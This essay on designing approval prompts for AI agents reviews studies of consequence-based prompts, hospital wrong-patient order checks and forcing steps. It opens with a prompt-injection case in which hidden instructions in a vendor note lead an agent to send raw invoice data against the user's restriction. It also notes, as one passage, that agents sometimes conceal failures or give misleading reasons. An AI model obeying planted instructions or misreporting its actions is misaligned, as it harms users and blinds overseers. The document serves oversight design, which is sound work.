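A prompt that shows only the next command can hide what the command will accomplish. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Instructions hidden in a vendor's note mislead the agent into copying raw invoice rows into report.csv and asking to send that file to the auditor. The tool, recipient and file name all look fine, even though sending the file would violate the user's instruction.

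Hossain and colleagues tested four prompts. The first briefly described the action, and the second added its exact details, such as the file and recipient. The third also included the user's original instructions and a log of every earlier step. The fourth contained the same facts as the third but organised them around the action's consequence. It quoted the user's restriction, stated that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor, and linked to the log entries supporting that statement. It left the person to judge whether the action broke the restriction.

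Eighty volunteers took part, 20 for each prompt. Each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe. The likelihood ratios below follow from the results:

| Prompt | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time | Likelihood ratio of an approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds | 0.60 |
| Exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds | 0.48 |
| Instructions and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds | 0.37 |
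| Consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds | 0.28 |

At these rates, approval of the short description would lower a 1% risk to 0.60%, and approval of the consequence prompt would lower it to 0.28%. Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts, and the further gain from organising them is uncertain. After adjustment, the consequence prompt reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log, but the plausible range runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. An 80% chance of detecting a difference of about eight points would require roughly 460 independent unsafe requests per prompt, and the study had 120.

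The catch rates would probably be lower in ordinary work, where far fewer than half of all requests are unsafe. The consequence prompt did no better than the log when a violation depended on a chain of steps. People approved seven of 30 such requests with each.

The approach also depends on software that can work out the consequence. In a separate test, Hossain and colleagues' monitor detected 107 of 120 violations, reported missing evidence for six and missed seven. A confident but incomplete statement could lead a person to approve one of those seven, so the researchers recommend testing whether people notice wrong summaries.

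Rules about consequences may not help if the prompts stay the same. Yan tested rules that participants wrote themselves in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), and all the groups saw the same descriptions of 18 actions. The rules changed which actions needed an answer but gave people no new facts to judge them by.

### Asking for a value or a restatement

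Hospital clinicians sometimes enter an order in the wrong patient's record. *Understanding and preventing wrong-patient electronic orders* (Adelman, Kalkut and colleagues, 2013) reports a randomised trial of two ways to prevent this, with 4,028 clinicians. One group confirmed the patient's displayed name, gender and age with a single click. Another had to type the patient's initials, gender and age before ordering. A third group had no extra step.

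The researchers counted orders that a clinician cancelled and soon re-entered for a different patient. About 76% of such events had proved to be real wrong-patient errors. Compared with no extra step, the click reduced the odds of such an event by 16% and typing by 40%.

Typing added 6.6 seconds to each ordering session, according to *Preventing Wrong-Patient Electronic Orders in the Emergency Department* (2016). Whether this is worth the time depends on how common errors are. Columbia University's *Our Impact* gives an earlier estimate of 58 wrong-patient orders per 100,000. At that rate, and with one order per session, typing would take about eight hours of clinicians' time for each error it prevented. If 1% of an agent's proposals were bad and typing worked equally well, preventing each error would take about 28 minutes.

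Pilots repeat air traffic controllers' instructions aloud so that the controllers can correct any mistakes. Hospitals have borrowed this practice, called read-back. *Improving patient safety by repeating (read-back) telephone reports of critical information* describes a trial in which laboratories asked people to repeat test results they had received by phone. The read-backs revealed 29 errors in 822 calls and added 12.8 seconds per call, or about six minutes for each error found.

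Read-back can still fail. Prabhakar, Cooper and colleagues (2012) point out in *Introducing standardized “readbacks” to improve patient safety in surgery* that a controller may not notice that a pilot has repeated an instruction wrongly, or the pilot may repeat it correctly and then do something else. People also skip it under pressure. In *The use of specific coordination behaviours to manage information processing*, a study of trauma teams, most confirmations were a plain "yes" or "OK" that did not repeat the message.

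In aviation, the person who will act on an instruction repeats it back. An agent can do the same by restating the request before acting, but the programmer can still answer "ok" without reading the restatement. The agent learns more if it asks for a value that isn't on the screen, such as "How long must a branch have been unused before I delete it?", because the programmer can't answer that with just "yes".

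### Making people think first

Cognitive forcing functions are steps that make people think before they accept a suggestion. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three of them with 199 people. Participants looked at photographs of meals and chose which high-carbohydrate ingredient to replace. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to make their own choice first, wait 30 seconds, or click to see the suggestion.

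When the AI was wrong, people who immediately saw its suggestion followed it 64% of the time and found the right ingredient 8% of the time. With the forcing steps, they followed it 48% of the time and found the right ingredient 27% of the time. People without AI help got 49% of the same questions right, so the steps recovered less than half of the lost accuracy. Across all questions, the forcing steps made almost no difference to accuracy (57% against 56%).

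An agent could use the same idea by asking the programmer which branches they still need before it shows its own list. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* recommends recording people's views before showing them the agent's. It also proposes short questions at high-stakes moments, such as "what assumption does this approval rest on?"

The evidence for reflective questions like that is mixed. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) asked 214 people to review an AI's plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained a planted error. One group identified the assumptions behind steps in the plan, another considered what would happen if a key step changed, a third did both, and a fourth did neither.

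The group that identified assumptions accepted the fewest faulty results, and the group that considered changes accepted the most, but neither rate differed significantly from that of the group given no questions. After the researchers adjusted for differences between people and tasks, the assumptions group had lower odds of judging a result correctly than the group given no questions. Participants rated the combination of both exercises as the most helpful, although it did not produce the best results. For now, asking a person for a fact the agent lacks seems better than giving them a general prompt to reflect.

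### Evidence from outside the agent's account

If an agent has misunderstood its own work, a person who reads only its summary may repeat the mistake. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* argues that a reviewer must be able to "independently see into the loop". It notes that agents sometimes conceal failures or give misleading reasons for their actions, and recommends checking their summaries against raw logs.

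Hossain and colleagues built their consequence prompt on a record kept by separate software, which logs the commands the agent actually issues and tracks which files it made from which others. Without the links between files, the monitor's detection of violations that depended on earlier steps fell from 86% to 60%.

Better evidence can help without adding another question. In *Association of Display of Patient Photographs in the Electronic Health Record*, a study of more than 2.5 million orders, clinicians made fewer wrong-patient errors when the record displayed the patient's photograph, and the photographs took them no extra time. The study was observational, so other differences between patients with and without photographs may explain part of the result.

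Distinctive names may help in the same way. Columbia University describes a neonatal unit that replaced names such as "Babygirl Jackson" with "Wendysgirl Jackson", using the mother's first name. The odds of a wrong-patient order fell by 36%, though this was a before-and-after comparison. A harness could give a live database a name and colour clearly unlike the test copy's.

### Rewriting a prompt

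Suppose the agent that was cleaning up old branches shows this prompt:

> Run `git push origin --delete $(cat stale.txt)`? (y/n)

The command deletes every branch listed in a file, but the prompt doesn't show the list, so a "yes" is almost no evidence that the deletion is safe.

The agent can start by naming the 14 branches and saying that they are on the team's server. A programmer who meant only the copies on their own computer can then notice the misunderstanding.

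Next, the harness can check the branches itself using Git, the program that stores the project's history. It finds that the main version already contains all the changes in 11 of them. For the other three, it can show who made the changes and when, which makes the possible loss clear. The agent can then replace the yes-or-no question with a choice:

> You asked: "clean up old branches."
>
> 14 branches on the team's server match. Deleting them removes them for everyone.
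>
> The main version already contains every change in 11 of them. It lacks changes from 3:
>
> - `pricing-test`: 2 changes by you, last in January
> - `export-v2`: 4 changes by Sam, last in May
> - `login-fix`: 9 changes by Dana, last one yesterday
>
> Source: Git server, 14:02. Open full record.
>
> What should I delete?
>
> - Old branches on your computer only
> - The 11 on the server
> - The 11 and these (type names): \_\_\_\_
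> - Nothing yet

The harness should not select an option in advance, because then pressing Enter would be another bare approval. Each answer now gives the agent something different to work with:

| Answer | What the agent can infer |
|---|---|
| Branches on the computer only | It misunderstood the request and has no permission to delete anything on the server |
| The 11 on the server | The programmer meant the server. The answer adds little about lost code, which the harness had already checked |
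| The 11 and `pricing-test` | The programmer probably recognised their own abandoned work |
| The 11 and `login-fix` | The programmer knows something about Dana's plans or overlooked yesterday's change, so the agent should check with Dana |
| The 11 and all three others | The programmer may have copied the list, so the agent should check with both Dana and Sam |
| Nothing yet | It must stop, though the programmer may only want time to look |
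| "Has Dana finished with `login-fix`?" | The programmer read the list and needs a fact that Dana can supply |

Suppose the agent assigns the four options probabilities of 30%, 50%, 15% and 5%. The answer can convey up to about 1.6 bits, more than eight times the limit for a prompt that people approve 97% of the time. But the answer conveys nothing if the programmer always picks the second option out of habit.

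The new prompt is about 90 words long and takes an average reader roughly 23 seconds to read. That is reasonable before the agent deletes a team's branches, but far too long before it lists the files in a folder.

### What agent platforms offer

Some platforms already let people do more than approve or reject an action. LangChain, a toolkit for building agents, lets a person edit a proposed action before it runs. Amazon's Bedrock Agents can return control to the person, who can change the details of an action or add context. OpenAI's browsing agent, Operator, had a watch mode that required the user to supervise it actively on sensitive sites such as email.

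An edit usually contains more oversight information than a bare approval because it gives the agent a specific value to use. But a person who can edit an action can still approve it without reading it.

Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, compared 21 proposed permission systems with five commercial agents and found large gaps in usability, transparency and user control. According to Salerno and colleagues, the commercial systems often leave users to choose between the burden of approving actions manually and letting a language model decide.

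### The costs of better questions

People may work around a prompt that gets in their way. US guidance once recommended that hospital software let clinicians open only one patient's record at a time. Later studies, including a randomised trial, found that this did not reduce wrong-patient errors. *Developing updated and new guidance to promote reliable patient identification* reports that some clinicians used colleagues' log-ins to get around the restriction, and the updated guidance drops the recommendation.

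Users of coding agents can avoid prompts more easily, because they can turn them off. In Hossain and colleagues' study, people caught 45% of unsafe requests with the short description and about 76% with the consequence prompt. If 41% of users responded to the consequence prompt by turning prompts off, and nothing else checked their agents' actions, users overall would catch about the same share with either design. If more than 41% did so, the consequence prompt would make users as a group less safe than the short description.

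People may also dislike the prompts that help them most. Participants in the study by Buçinca and colleagues found the forcing steps more complex than immediate suggestions. Those who liked or trusted a system more tended to do worse when its AI was wrong. A company that chooses prompts by user satisfaction alone could therefore pick a design that makes mistakes harder to catch.

The forcing steps may also help some people more than others. On the full task of choosing both the ingredient to remove and its replacement, they raised the share of correct answers when the AI was wrong from 2% to 11% among people who enjoy demanding thought. Among the others, the share rose from 3% to 6%, which could be chance.

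Typed answers can become automatic too. *Preventing Wrong-Patient Electronic Orders in the Emergency Department* reports that wrong-patient orders fell from about six a week to four when clinicians had to enter a patient's initials and birth year. But the patient's details were still visible behind the prompt, so clinicians could copy them without checking that they had the right patient. The step added 6.2 seconds at first and 4.0 for clinicians who knew the system better, who may have been checking faster or just copying.

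An agent can make copying harder by changing which fact it asks for. Before one deletion it might ask how old a branch must be to qualify, and before another, who else uses the database. It should ask only when it needs the answer, because a programmer who sees the agent ignore their answers will soon type anything.
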